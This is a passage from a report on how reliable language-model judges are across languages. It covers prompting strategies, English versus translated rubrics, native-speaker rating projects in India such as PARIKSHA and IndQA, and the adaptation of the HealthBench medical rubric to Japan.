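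### Prompts that suit one judge and not another

Developers often try to improve a judge by changing its prompt, for example by asking it to reason step by step, showing it examples of good and bad answers, or telling it to act as a professional translator. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (October 2026) tested nine such strategies on four judges: Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5.

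The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of strategy for only 1.2%. The combination of judge and strategy accounted for another 5.6%, so a strategy's effect depended heavily on which judge was using it. When the researchers ranked the strategies by average score, the judges' rankings correlated at 0.46 for translations involving well-resourced languages and 0.04 for low-resource ones. Knowing that a prompt works well for one judge in Yoruba therefore barely helps predict how it will work for another.

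Writing the instructions and rubric in the language of the answer produced the clearest reversal. It raised Gemma's average score by 0.83 points out of 5 and lowered Aya's by 0.32, with a drop of 2.16 in Yoruba. Part of Gemma's rise probably has nothing to do with language, because its scores were unusually low under the plain English prompt and recovered under the other strategies too.

Higher scores also aren't necessarily better. On translations into and from African languages, which people had also rated, Gemma's scores had their highest correlation with the human ratings when the prompts were translated (0.455), and Aya's had their lowest (0.219). These correlations are more persuasive than the change in average scores, although native speakers had checked the prompts in only some of the languages.

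On summaries, the spread of scores between languages was nearly the same with step-by-step reasoning (2.1% of the average score) as with examples (2.5%). Step-by-step reasoning looked by far the most consistent strategy overall, but that comparison is unfair because the researchers did not use it on translations, where scores varied most.

### Using disagreement to revise a verdict

*When Languages Disagree* (June 2026) treats inconsistency as useful information. If a judge accepts an answer in Italian and rejects it in Turkish, it has a reason to look again. The method works like this:

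1. The judge translates the item into several languages, four in the main experiment.
2. It gives a verdict and a reason for each version separately.
3. It stops if more than 80% of the pairs of languages agree. With four versions, a 3–1 split means that only three of the six pairs agree, so the verdict has to be unanimous.
4. Otherwise it reads all the earlier verdicts and reasons and judges again, for up to three rounds.

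The judge needs no extra training and never sees the right answer. Roughly half the answers it judged were wrong, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. The results for a small Qwen model were:

| Type of question | Accuracy at first | After reconsidering in one language | After comparing languages | Change in kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 58.6% | 60.7% | 63.4% | 0.40 → 0.45 |
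| What a pronoun refers to | 67.0% | 68.8% | 72.9% | 0.22 → 0.39 |
| Story endings | 74.5% | 75.6% | 78.8% | 0.24 → 0.32 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.5% | 63.5% | 63.9% | 0.20 → 0.22 |
| Exam questions | 56.2% | 58.5% | 60.3% | 0.55 → 0.57 |

Thinking again in just one language produced between a quarter and two thirds of each gain, and comparing languages produced the rest. Stronger models also improved, with accuracy on causes and effects rising from 82.8% to 85.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 85.5% to 88.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Taking a majority vote across languages was much less reliable, and lowered the small Qwen model's accuracy on causes and effects to 49%.

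The researchers also argue that different languages hold complementary knowledge, because at least one language usually produces the right verdict. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since at least one of four random guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right 94% of the time. The improvement in actual verdicts is better evidence.

The judge's accuracy peaked in the third round, but its consistency kept rising through the fifth.

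### When the same content deserves the same verdict

All of these tests treat it as a fault when a judge rates the same answer differently in different languages. That is clearly right for factual correctness, because an accurate translation doesn't change whether an answer is correct. It is less clear for tone, order and detail. A reply that is friendly in English may be too familiar when translated literally into Korean, and it would then be right for a judge to score the Korean version lower.

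The five tasks that Fu and Liu used differ a good deal in this respect. The last column gives GPT-4o's agreement between two languages, calculated as before.

| Task | Does equivalent content deserve the same verdict? | GPT-4o's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems | Yes, except perhaps for how much working to show | 80% |
| Passage questions | Almost always | 91% |
| Summaries | Yes for the facts, less so for which details to keep | 79% |
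| Next line of a conversation | Only partly, because tone and politeness matter | 80% |
| Translations | Often not, because each version is a different piece of writing | 80% |

On translation tasks, the German and Hebrew versions of an English sentence may come from translators of different skill, so a judge could reasonably prefer one. Fu and Liu's low kappas on translation are therefore weak evidence of a fault in the judge.

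But respect for local standards can't explain the results as a whole. If it did, judges should be most consistent on math, where local standards hardly matter. GPT-4o was no more consistent on math than on conversation, and it mistakenly gave different verdicts in two languages on about one correct solution in five.

An explanation usually mixes both kinds of content. In a leaflet that tells a patient why an antibiotic won't cure a cold, the claim that antibiotics don't kill viruses should pass in every language. How bluntly to say so, and whether to begin with the advice or the reason, could properly depend on the reader. A single overall grade combines these, so a developer who wants to test consistency would do better to score them separately and require the same verdict only on the facts. The self-evolving method likewise suits questions with a right answer, but on tone it might lead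 a judge to abandon a correct local verdict.

### How researchers check their judges

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. Of 650 papers that mentioned language-model judges in their title or abstract, 49 also mentioned multilingual or low-resource work, and only 33 of those used a model to evaluate texts in those settings. The search would have missed papers that named a particular language instead of using those general terms, so 33 is probably an undercount.

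In 23 of the 33 papers, researchers compared the judge with human ratings or known right answers in at least one language. Two others, including Fu and Liu's, tested only the judge's consistency, and eight had no check. Researchers often checked the judge only in languages where people already had the most reason to trust it. One team built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Three of the eight papers without any check used judges on low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba.

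The judges also lacked variety. GPT models appeared in 26 of the papers, and 15 papers used only one family of models. No paper covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

The survey makes four main recommendations:

- Validate the judge in every language where it will be used.
- Keep people involved, at least on a sample, and record who they are and how well they know the language and subject.
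- Check whether a simpler metric would work as well.
- Consider culture and subject matter as well as language, since a judge can be fluent in a language and still miss what its speakers mean.

The first of these need not be expensive. Chung and Freienthal suggest starting with about 100 expert-rated examples in the target language. If a judge agreed with the experts on 80 of 100 examples, its true agreement rate would probably be between about 72% and 88%. That is precise enough to catch a judge that fails badly in Estonian, but not to tell whether it is slightly worse in Estonian than in English.

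## Whether the rubric itself should be translated

Language-model judges have usually done at least as well with English rubrics as with rubrics in the language of the text being graded, and sometimes much better. This is the strongest evidence that English-based standards transfer, because it suggests that a developer can leave a rubric in English and still get good verdicts on explanations in other languages, such as those written by pupils at a Basque school.

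### English rubrics for Basque answers

Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, trained and tested judges in English, Spanish and Basque. Each item contained a task, an answer to grade from 1 to 5, a rubric and a reference answer. They prepared the Spanish and Basque items in two ways, shown here for Basque:

| | Full translation | Partial translation |
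|---|---|---|
| Task and answer to grade | Basque | Basque |
| Rubric, reference answer and instructions to the judge | Basque | English |

They trained existing models to judge answers, using 100,000 graded examples that other models had translated from English. They then measured how closely these judges' scores correlated with the correct scores on RECON, a set of 500 graded answers.

Judges did better when tested with English rubrics than with translated ones, whichever they had trained on. On the test with English rubrics, judges trained with English rubrics reached a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for those trained with translated ones. Part of that gap may come from the change of language between training and testing. But that change can't explain why judges trained with translated rubrics also did better when tested with English rubrics than with translated ones.

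Poor translation of the test is probably not the main cause either. Professional translators corrected the Spanish and Basque versions of RECON, and judges' scores on the corrected and uncorrected versions differed significantly in only one of twelve comparisons.

The reference answer changed language along with the rubric, and that change could account for some of the effect. *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RECON, tested this in French. The judge's agreement with the correct scores (weighted kappa) was 0.75 with English reference answers and 0.73 with French ones. The reference answer's language made little difference in French, but it might matter more in Basque, which models handle less well.

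The simplest explanation is that these judge models understand English instructions best. If so, the result reflects how well they understand the language of the instructions more than how good the rubric is.

### Training languages and model size

Zubiaga and colleagues also varied the training language. These are the average correlations for three models with 8 billion parameters:

| Training language | Tested in English | Tested in Spanish | Tested in Basque |
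|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.602 | 0.468 | 0.567 |
| English | 0.840 | 0.663 | 0.636 |
| Spanish | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.671 |
| Basque | 0.755 | 0.757 | 0.724 |
| All three | 0.793 | 0.785 | 0.766 |

Training in any language improved judging in all of them, so much of the skill of following a rubric transfers between languages. Judges trained in English and tested in Spanish averaged 0.663, which understates this transfer because one model scored only 0.447. The other two scored 0.766 and 0.775, close to the 0.787 that each reached after training in Spanish.

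Training in all three languages gave the best results in Spanish and Basque, but not in English. The training set was also three times as large, because each example appeared in all three languages, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

Model size mattered mainly for untrained judges. In Basque, the untrained Llama model's correlation rose from 0.388 with 8 billion parameters to 0.734 with 70 billion. After training in all three languages, it rose only from 0.732 to 0.774. The small version of Latxa, a Llama model adapted to Basque, reached 0.805 after training. GPT-5.2, without special training for the task, had a lower correlation (0.700), but its errors were about the same size.

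Using a model already adapted to Basque helped more than using training examples in Basque. Latxa, a Llama model adapted to Basque, scored 0.760 on Basque answers after training on English examples, while an ordinary Llama model trained on Basque examples scored 0.717.

### mR3 and its rubrics

Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, compared English and translated rubrics in many more languages. mR3 is a family of judges trained to follow whatever rubric they receive. The team made the training data like this:

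1. It collected more than 3 million examples with known verdicts, covering math, coding, general knowledge, safety and people's preferences between answers.
2. Where an example had no rubric, GPT-4.1 wrote one in English. GPT-4.1 also translated the rubrics into the other languages.
3. A large model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged each example three times: with an English rubric, with a translated one, and with a translated one while also reasoning in that language.
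4. The team kept an example only if all three verdicts were correct, and dropped those that a smaller model always got right.
5. It selected 100,000 of the remaining 441,199 examples, favoring hard ones.

Step 4 makes the three ways of judging easier to compare, but it removes every example where translating the rubric changed the verdict. Those examples would have been the most useful for finding out which criteria depend on language.

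The data covers 72 languages, but eight well-resourced ones supply 61% of the examples. Another 22, including Klingon, have only 34 examples in total.

The largest mR3 model, with 14 billion parameters, averaged 85.0% on four tests of choosing the better of two answers, compared with 84.1% for GPT-OSS-120B, which is about nine times as large. mR3 scored slightly lower than GPT-OSS-120B on general knowledge (70.6% against 71.7%), math (94.0% against 94.7%) and detecting toxic text (90.2 against 91.3 on a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms).

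Three of the four tests of choosing between answers allow a comparison of English and translated rubrics in other languages. m-RewardBench is an English test translated into 23 languages, MM-Eval is a multilingual test with several kinds of item, and IndoPref has Indonesian prompts and human verdicts. The percentages of correct choices with English rubrics, then with translated ones, were:

| Judge | m-RewardBench | MM-Eval | IndoPref |
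|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 84.6 → 82.0 | 80.5 → 75.7 | 68.9 → 66.8 |
| mR3, 4 billion parameters | 87.3 → 87.5 | 83.0 → 81.9 | 72.0 → 71.1 |
| mR3, 14 billion parameters | 89.1 → 89.2 | 85.9 → 85.4 | 73.7 → 74.2 |

Translating the rubric hurt the small untrained model most and made almost no difference to the largest trained one. This supports the idea that English rubrics have an advantage because judges are weaker in other languages. That advantage may therefore be even smaller for the best models of late 2026. A school with a strong judge could then choose whichever rubric language is most convenient for its teachers.

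### What native speakers checked

Twenty native speakers of 12 languages rated mR3's rubrics from 1 to 3. The rubrics averaged 2.93 for "plausibility" (how well a rubric fits its task, not how convincing an explanation is) and 2.72 for both ease of scoring and translation quality.

Ten of the 12 languages scored a perfect 3.0 for plausibility, and Korean scored lowest, at 2.5. Ease of scoring varied more, falling to 2.2 in Portuguese and 2.0 in Javanese. Vietnamese raters found some phrasing too literal, and the Javanese rater noticed a lot of Indonesian mixed in. Seven languages had only one rater, so these differences may just reflect how strict individual raters were.

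The check shows that the translated rubrics are mostly usable, but not that they contain the criteria local readers would choose. Under one of mR3's rubrics, the judge should consider safety, helpfulness, relevance, conciseness, politeness and coverage, in that order, and the Korean translation keeps the order. A Korean rater could agree that all six suit the task and still think that politeness should come before conciseness. Nobody asked raters to reorder the criteria or write their own.

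Native speakers also rated the judges' reasoning, and their ratings differed from the benchmark results. The largest mR3 model did better on MM-Eval when it reasoned in English with an English rubric. But Spanish, Bengali and Albanian raters found its reasoning more factually accurate when it was in their own language. The Javanese rater preferred the English. Anugraha and colleagues suggest that bias in the benchmarks may partly explain the lower scores for reasoning in other languages.

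### How MM-Eval tests a judge

Testing a judge, or meta-evaluation, requires items whose correct verdict is already known. *MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) gives a judge a prompt with two answers, one of them better, and counts how often it scores the better one higher. Guessing would be right half the time. The paper reports an average of 68.9% for twelve judges, although the totals in its results average 66.7%. Judges have improved quickly since then, with the largest mR3 model reaching 86% a year later.

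Many multilingual tests are translations of English ones. Son and colleagues object that translation can introduce errors that affect the verdict and leaves out problems specific to other languages. MM-Eval therefore includes items that nobody could produce by translating an English test, such as questions about which words rhyme. "Cat" and "hat" rhyme in English, but their Spanish translations, *gato* and *sombrero*, do not. People with a background in linguistics or language teaching compiled the word lists, and native speakers reviewed them.

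In other items, the worse answer contains stray words from another language. GPT-4o preferred the clean answer 74% of the time in Spanish but only 63% in Basque. A Basque reader would probably notice most of these words, so these items reveal a weakness that a translated test could miss. They don't test whether a judge can tell such mistakes from the ordinary mixing of languages in the Nairobi chats.

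A further subset has the same reading tests in 122 languages, and it shows how badly a judge can misread a language it doesn't know. The judge Prometheus 2 gave one test 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, where it criticized a question about a device's battery life that was not in the text.

Son and colleagues also checked whether MM-Eval predicts how useful a judge is in practice. Five reward models each picked the best of 32 solutions to competition math problems in many languages. The models' scores on MM-Eval closely tracked their success at this task, but their scores on RewardBench (an English test) and its translated version did not. Five models is a very small sample, but the result is a reason for caution about relying on translated tests, even for questions with right answers.

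### Where the correct verdicts came from

The success of English rubrics is weaker evidence that they work in other languages if the correct verdicts were also set in English. For RECON, GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each question and then an answer meant to earn a particular score. Doddapaneni and colleagues checked that the answers matched their intended scores. Zubiaga and colleagues translated the items into Spanish and Basque and kept the original scores.

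Suppose a rubric gives 2 out of 5 to an explanation that leaves its main reason until the end, and GPT-4o writes an English explanation that fits this description. The test keeps 2 as the correct score for the Basque version. If Basque teachers would give that version a 4, the test counts their score as wrong and a judge's score of 2 as right. Basque teachers might well agree with the 2, but the test can't show whether they would.

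| Test | Source of the correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| RECON in Spanish and Basque | The score GPT-4o aimed for in English |
| FLASK in Spanish and Basque | People's scores for the English originals |
| m-RewardBench | Verdicts on the English originals |
| MM-Eval, math and word items | Right answers, checked in each language for the word items |
| MM-Eval, chat | People's rankings of answers in seven languages |
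| IndoPref | People's choices between answers to Indonesian prompts |
| Doddapaneni and colleagues' extra test | Native speakers' scores in Bengali, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu |

Verdicts carried over from English are fine for facts. For tone, order and detail, a high score on RECON shows that a judge can apply GPT-4o's English standard to Basque text, but not that Basque readers share that standard.

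### Comparing judges with people

Zubiaga and colleagues' second test, FLASK, uses human scores instead of GPT-4o's, and English rubrics had no clear advantage on it. When tested with English rubrics, judges trained with English rubrics were typically off by about 2.1 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for judges trained with translated rubrics. The first group did worse because it gave too many extreme scores.

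Training could make a judge agree less with people. After training, the large Latxa model's correlation with the correct scores for Basque answers rose from 0.750 to 0.831 on RECON but fell from 0.424 to 0.336 on FLASK. The FLASK correlation also fell in English, from 0.594 to 0.440. GPT models produced both the training examples and RECON by much the same method, so the judge probably learned patterns specific to those models as well as how to grade in general. The small Latxa model improved on both tests, perhaps because it had more to learn.

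FLASK can't show what Basque readers want either, because its human raters scored English answers. Tests that use local people's judgments are better evidence, and their results are fairly encouraging. On MM-Eval's chat items, GPT-4 agreed with people's rankings 69% of the time in English and between 68% and 83% in the other six languages. But there are only 444 of these items in total, and all the languages except Chinese are European.

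On IndoPref, the largest mR3 model using English rubrics agreed with people on 83% of open questions but only 46% of translation tasks, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, so the test doesn't show whether Indonesians would have written better ones.

Doddapaneni and colleagues' extra test shows most clearly what inherited verdicts can miss. They trained a judge called Hercule with English rubrics, then compared its scores with the average scores of three native speakers per language:

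| Language | Agreement with RECON's scores (kappa) | Correlation with native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Hindi | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Telugu | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Urdu | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The two columns use different measures, so values can be compared only within each column. By RECON's scores, Hercule was as good in Bengali as in Urdu, but it matched Bengali speakers much less well than Urdu speakers. A developer who looked only at RECON would have missed this difference. Some of it may be noise, because each language had only 100 answers and the speakers agreed only modestly with one another (0.38 to 0.46). Still, the results in Telugu and Urdu show that a judge with English rubrics can come close to local speakers' judgments.

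### Local criteria in an English rubric

The language of a rubric and the source of its criteria are separate choices. The Basque school could ask its teachers to write the criteria in Basque, then give the judge an English translation. None of these studies tested this approach, but if English rubrics work better only because judges read English well, it would keep that advantage without applying an English-based standard.

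The school could test this with about 100 pupils' explanations. Teachers would grade them without seeing the English rubric, and the judge would grade them twice, once with the English rubric and once with the teachers' criteria in English. If the judge's grades were closer to the teachers' grades when it used their criteria, the English rubric was missing something that mattered to the teachers.

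## Native raters and native-written rubrics in India

The Basque school could ask its teachers to grade explanations or to write the criteria. Two large projects in India have each tried one of these approaches. In 2024, researchers from Microsoft and the data company Karya collected about 90,000 judgments from native speakers of ten Indian languages. In November 2025, OpenAI released a test whose questions and rubrics came from Indian experts.

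### Ninety thousand judgments

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) tested 30 language models on 20 questions in each language. Native speakers wrote the questions separately for each language, with five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. Some called for explanations, such as a Kannada question about why film actors become prominent in politics in neighboring states but not in Karnataka.

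Karya recruits workers from every Indian state, especially from rural and marginalized communities. Three native speakers judged each item on a smartphone, and GPT-4 judged the same items. In one task, they picked the better of two answers or called a tie. In the other, they scored a single answer from 0 to 2 for its language, 0 to 2 for how well it did the task, and 0 or 1 for whether it was free of invented facts, for a maximum total of 5.

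The kappas, averaged across languages, were:

| Questions | Comparing: among people | Comparing: GPT-4 and people | Scoring: among people | Scoring: GPT-4 and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

People agreed with one another almost as well when scoring as when comparing, with raw agreement of 70% on both tasks. GPT-4's raw agreement with them, however, fell from 69% when comparing to 61% when scoring.

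The 0.49 for comparisons overstates how closely GPT-4 matched a native rater. The study compared GPT-4 with the majority verdict of three people, but compared people with one another. A majority verdict is usually more consistent than one person's, so it was easier for GPT-4 to agree with.

The averages also hide differences between languages. GPT-4's agreement with people on comparisons was very low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, and on scores it was lowest in Bengali and Odia. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* still cited these results in 2026 as evidence that an LLM judge's reliability depends on the language.

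Cultural questions were harder for GPT-4 on both tasks. On comparisons, much of the drop in its agreement with people may have come from the questions themselves, since people also agreed less with each other. On scores, agreement among people hardly changed, while GPT-4's agreement with them fell from 0.37 to 0.24, which is better evidence that GPT-4 lacked the necessary knowledge.

### Why comparing two answers may transfer better

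A judge can tell which of two Odia answers is better without knowing how good an Odia answer must be to earn a 2, which it would need to know to score them. If it is too generous by the same amount to every Odia answer, its scores will be too high, but the error won't affect its comparisons. In measurement invariance terms, this constant error is a shift in the intercept, which cancels out when both answers are in the same language.

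GPT-4 scored answers in Odia higher than people did. It gave GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers an average of 4.60 out of 5, while people gave them 0. But when comparing answers, people and GPT-4 both ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo tenth out of 14 models. The scoring procedure may explain part of the gap, because people could mark an answer as "gibberish", which automatically gave it the lowest score, while GPT-4 scored each quality separately.

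Generosity does more harm when scores reach the top of the scale. These are the average scores of five models in Bengali:

| Model | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.35 | 5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 4.05 | 5 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 3.35 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 2.15 | 5 |
| SamwaadLLM | 2.05 | 5 |

A developer could not have used GPT-4's scores to tell the best of these models from the worst. Comparisons force a judge to look for a difference, but GPT-4's comparisons did not match people's especially well in Bengali either.

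Watts and colleagues also ranked the models in each language. GPT-4's rankings agreed more closely with people's when they came from comparisons (average Kendall's tau of 0.76) than when they came from scores (0.65). Part of this difference may be due to the amount of data. In Marathi, for example, each model took part in at least 220 comparisons but received only 60 scores from GPT-4. In Telugu, scores gave closer agreement than comparisons, with a tau of 0.91 versus 0.70.

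Other biases don't cancel out in comparisons. A judge that favors its own style will still favor it, and GPT-4 ranked itself 1.4 places higher on average than people did. Comparisons also can't show that both answers are bad. When people had found invented facts in both answers, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. A hospital choosing between two chatbots could reasonably start with comparisons, but it would need scores, or a doctor, to decide whether the winner was safe to use.

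### What the raters liked

The raters were local, but they did not write the scoring criteria, which Watts and colleagues adapted from earlier research. The researchers told GPT-4 to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and detail when comparing answers. After reading some of the results, they noticed that people tended to prefer friendly, well-formatted, colloquial answers that explained things with examples.

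A rubric for explanations in these languages might therefore include "uses everyday language" and "gives an example". This is only an informal observation, and English-speaking readers may well like the same things. But the raters also recorded a spoken reason for each comparison. Researchers could sort these reasons by topic to find out which criteria the raters used, and so build a rubric from native speakers' judgments with little effort.

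The study recorded only that the raters were native speakers, so it can't show whether people from different backgrounds, such as farmers and teachers, wanted different explanations. Some raters also found the idea of an invented fact tricky, and they had to search online to check for one. Native speakers without medical training can judge well whether they can follow an explanation of back pain, but not necessarily whether it is right.

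### Criteria written by 261 experts

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test for which experts wrote both the questions and the grading criteria. IndQA has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English). The questions cover ten subjects, from food and religion to law and sport. The 261 experts include journalists, scholars, a Telugu actor and screenwriter, and a chess grandmaster.

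Each question comes with an English translation, an ideal answer and a weighted list of things an answer should include or avoid. A language model checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is

score = points for the criteria met / total points available.

An IndQA-style rubric for the Kannada question about film actors might look like this (the criteria, points and verdicts are invented):

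| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a reason based on how Karnataka's political parties work | 6 | No |
| Mentions that the film star Rajkumar stayed out of politics despite his popularity | 4 | Yes |
| Compares Karnataka with a state where a film star led the government | 3 | Yes |
| Avoids claiming that no Kannada actor has held office | 2 | Yes |

The answer scores (4 + 3 + 2) / 15 = 60%. Another expert might think that Rajkumar's choice mattered more than the party system and swap the first two weights, which would raise the score to 73%. The disagreement is again about personal and situational causes, and two experts from the same city can have it.

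Native authorship avoids the problem with RECON's Basque version, whose correct scores came from English. If a Kannada expert decides what a good Kannada answer contains, nobody has to assume that an English standard transfers. Native authors also write questions that an American team would be unlikely to think of. OpenAI had other experts review each item, which should catch some eccentric criteria.

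However, experts and ordinary readers may want different things from an answer. A historian may give most of the points for completeness, while the people Karya recruited might prefer a shorter answer with an example. IndQA's experts also all spoke both English and the language they wrote in, so their expectations may be closer to those of English-speaking readers than many Indians' are. One could test whether ordinary readers agree with the experts by giving native speakers pairs of answers that IndQA scores differently and asking which they prefer.

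### A model still does the grading

Expert criteria don't help if the grader misapplies them. OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for how often its grader agrees with the experts, in any language. Such a figure would be useful because GPT-4 was poor at scoring in Bengali and Odia.

But IndQA's grader has an easier job than GPT-4 had. Checking whether an answer mentions Rajkumar is much narrower than judging how well it did the task, and the criterion supplies local knowledge that the grader might lack. Current models are also far stronger than the GPT-4 of 2024. The grader is more likely to go wrong on criteria that need interpretation, such as whether an answer treats a religious custom respectfully. Having the experts who wrote the criteria check the grader's decisions on 100 of them per language would show whether this is a serious problem.

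### What the filter does to the scores

OpenAI tested each IndQA question on its strongest models at the time (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept it only if most of them failed to give an acceptable answer. This leaves room for later models to improve, but it also removed many of the easier questions. GPT-5 scored below 40% on IndQA, according to the website Parameter, but that doesn't mean it would fail most questions that Indians ask it.

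The filter may also make comparisons between companies unfair. OpenAI warns that it could disadvantage OpenAI's own models, because the questions are ones those models specifically got wrong.

The filter can also concentrate faulty rubrics. Suppose experts draft 1,000 questions, and 50 have a criterion so narrow that even good answers fail. If the models fail all 50 and 30% of the other 950, the final test has 335 questions, and the share with faulty rubrics rises from 5% to about 15%. Expert review reduces this risk, but reviewers should look hardest at the questions that every model fails.

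### Local questions and comparable scores

IndQA can't show whether a model is better in Tamil than in Punjabi, because each language has its own questions. OpenAI says this, and plans to use the test to track progress within a family of models. The same limit applies to the Microsoft and Karya study, although its health and finance questions were similar across languages.

The filter adds to the difficulty. If OpenAI's models could answer 70% of the draft questions in Hindi and 30% in Odia, removing most of the questions they could answer would leave low scores in both languages and hide much of the gap.

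Translating one set of questions into all 12 languages would make the scores easier to compare, but would lose much of what the experts contributed. A question about a Telugu birth custom may make little sense to a Punjabi speaker. A compromise would be to add a few shared questions, for instance on health, and let experts in each language write their own criteria for judging the answers.

That would also help show whether experts in different languages wrote different kinds of criteria. OpenAI's announcement covers models' performance by language and subject but does not analyze the criteria. Even if Bengali rubrics rewarded context more than Gujarati ones, the reason might be that more of the Bengali questions were about history. If experts in each language wrote criteria for the same questions, researchers could count how many points each group gave to facts, examples, order and tone.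 They would need several experts per language to rule out personal taste.

With the English translations, a developer could already ask a model the same question in Kannada and in English and grade both answers by the same rubric. A lower score in Kannada would suggest that the model knows the answer but can't express it as well in Kannada, or that the grader reads Kannada less well.

### Indian benchmarks in 2026

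OpenAI does not seem to have published IndQA results for its 2026 models. Commentary on the test has focused more on access than on the quality of the criteria. Parameter argued that IndQA's success depends on public data and open leaderboards. IBM's *Can your AI reason across the Indic language spectrum?* argues generally for open benchmarks and promotes IBM's own, MILU, which covers 11 Indian languages. Access matters particularly for rubrics because outsiders need to see the criteria to challenge them.

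IndQA has not become a common standard in India. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that no Indian-language benchmark had become one, and that developers mostly report their own results on different tests. New benchmarks keep appearing. India's IT ministry released *Inspect India Evals* (2026), which includes a cultural knowledge test that, much like IndQA, uses a language model to grade answers with rubrics. In August, the research group AI4Bharat and the company Josh Talks AI launched Voice of India, which will assess cultural appropriateness among other things, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026).

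Some of this research still has few native raters. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) compared automatic metrics with native speakers' scores for Hindi, Telugu and Kannada written in the Latin alphabet, but had only one rater per language. The researchers also gave the raters a score from Claude Opus 4.8 for reference, though they report that the raters scored every answer without relying on it.

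## A medical rubric moved from its source countries to Japan

Adapting an existing rubric to another country takes less expert time than writing criteria from scratch, as IndQA's 261 experts did. Researchers in Japan adapted the rubric of HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, and compared the result with a plain translation.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a user message that the model under test must answer. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), physicians wrote a separate set of criteria for each conversation, and GPT-4.1 checks whether the reply meets each one. Every criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, instruction following, and context awareness, which covers how well a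 reply responds to the user's situation.

Some criteria describe faults and carry negative points, so a reply that meets one of them loses points. The score is

score = total points for the criteria met / total of all positive points

Suppose someone writes in Japanese that their father has crushing chest pain, and a chatbot tells them to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. An invented rubric, with one criterion left over from Brazil, might score the reply like this:

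| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call 192, Brazil's ambulance number | +9 | No |
| Tells the user not to drive to the hospital | +6 | Yes |
| Explains why the pain could be a heart attack | +5 | Yes |
| Asks how long the pain has lasted | +4 | No |
| Advises waiting to see if the pain passes | −8 | No |
| Uses overly technical terms | −3 | Yes |

The positive points add up to 24. The reply earns 6 + 5 − 3 = 8 points, so it scores 8 / 24 = 0.33. If the first criterion required the Japanese number, the reply would earn 17 points and score 0.71. A model's overall score is the average of its scores across conversations.

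### Physicians from 60 countries, criteria in English

HealthBench's criteria are in English, but the 262 physicians who wrote them practiced in 60 countries. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) found that 85.0% of the conversations are in English, 3.8% in Spanish, 3.5% in Portuguese and the rest in 29 other languages. Most of the conversations are synthetic rather than records of real patients.

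A criterion written in English can therefore be based on health care in Brazil or the United States. The Brazilian ambulance number in the example comes from a HealthBench criterion. *Beyond the Rubric* also found American assumptions. When a user asked how much it costs to have a contraceptive coil fitted, a chatbot built for women in Mumbai answered that government hospitals do it for free. It lost points for not mentioning US insurance or a price in dollars. Translating such criteria would not remove the assumptions about Brazilian or American health care.

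### The first Japanese test

Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, had GPT-4.1 translate all 5,000 conversations into Japanese and then reply to them. GPT-4.1 also graded the replies, using the original English criteria. Its overall score was 0.446, compared with 0.479 on the original conversations. Some axes fell much more than others:

| Axis | Original | Japanese | Change |
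|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.631 | 0.395 | −0.236 |
| Communication quality | 0.762 | 0.637 | −0.125 |
| Accuracy | 0.604 | 0.536 | −0.068 |
| Completeness | 0.393 | 0.329 | −0.064 |
| Context awareness | 0.381 | 0.343 | −0.038 |

The paper's text gives 0.586 for communication quality in Japanese, while its table gives 0.637. Either way, this axis had the second-largest drop.

Hisada and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 kept its medical knowledge in Japanese but did not phrase its replies as the English criteria required. That is plausible, but the comparison is rough because they ran the Japanese test once and took the original scores from OpenAI's paper. Grading against English criteria isn't necessarily a problem, since judges often do at least as well with English rubrics as with translated ones.

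The paper's main example is a reply to someone who has just learned that they have type 2 diabetes. GPT-4.1 recommended fish, tofu and natto (fermented soybeans) as sources of protein, which suits a Japanese diet. The criterion listed foods such as tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt, and the grader failed the reply partly for not naming them. But the grader also cited the lack of a recommendation to eat more protein to feel full, which the criterion required too. Under HealthBench's grading instructions, a reply need not include every item in a list of examples. So the mismatch in foods may not have been the only reason the reply failed, and the grader may have applied the criterion too literally.

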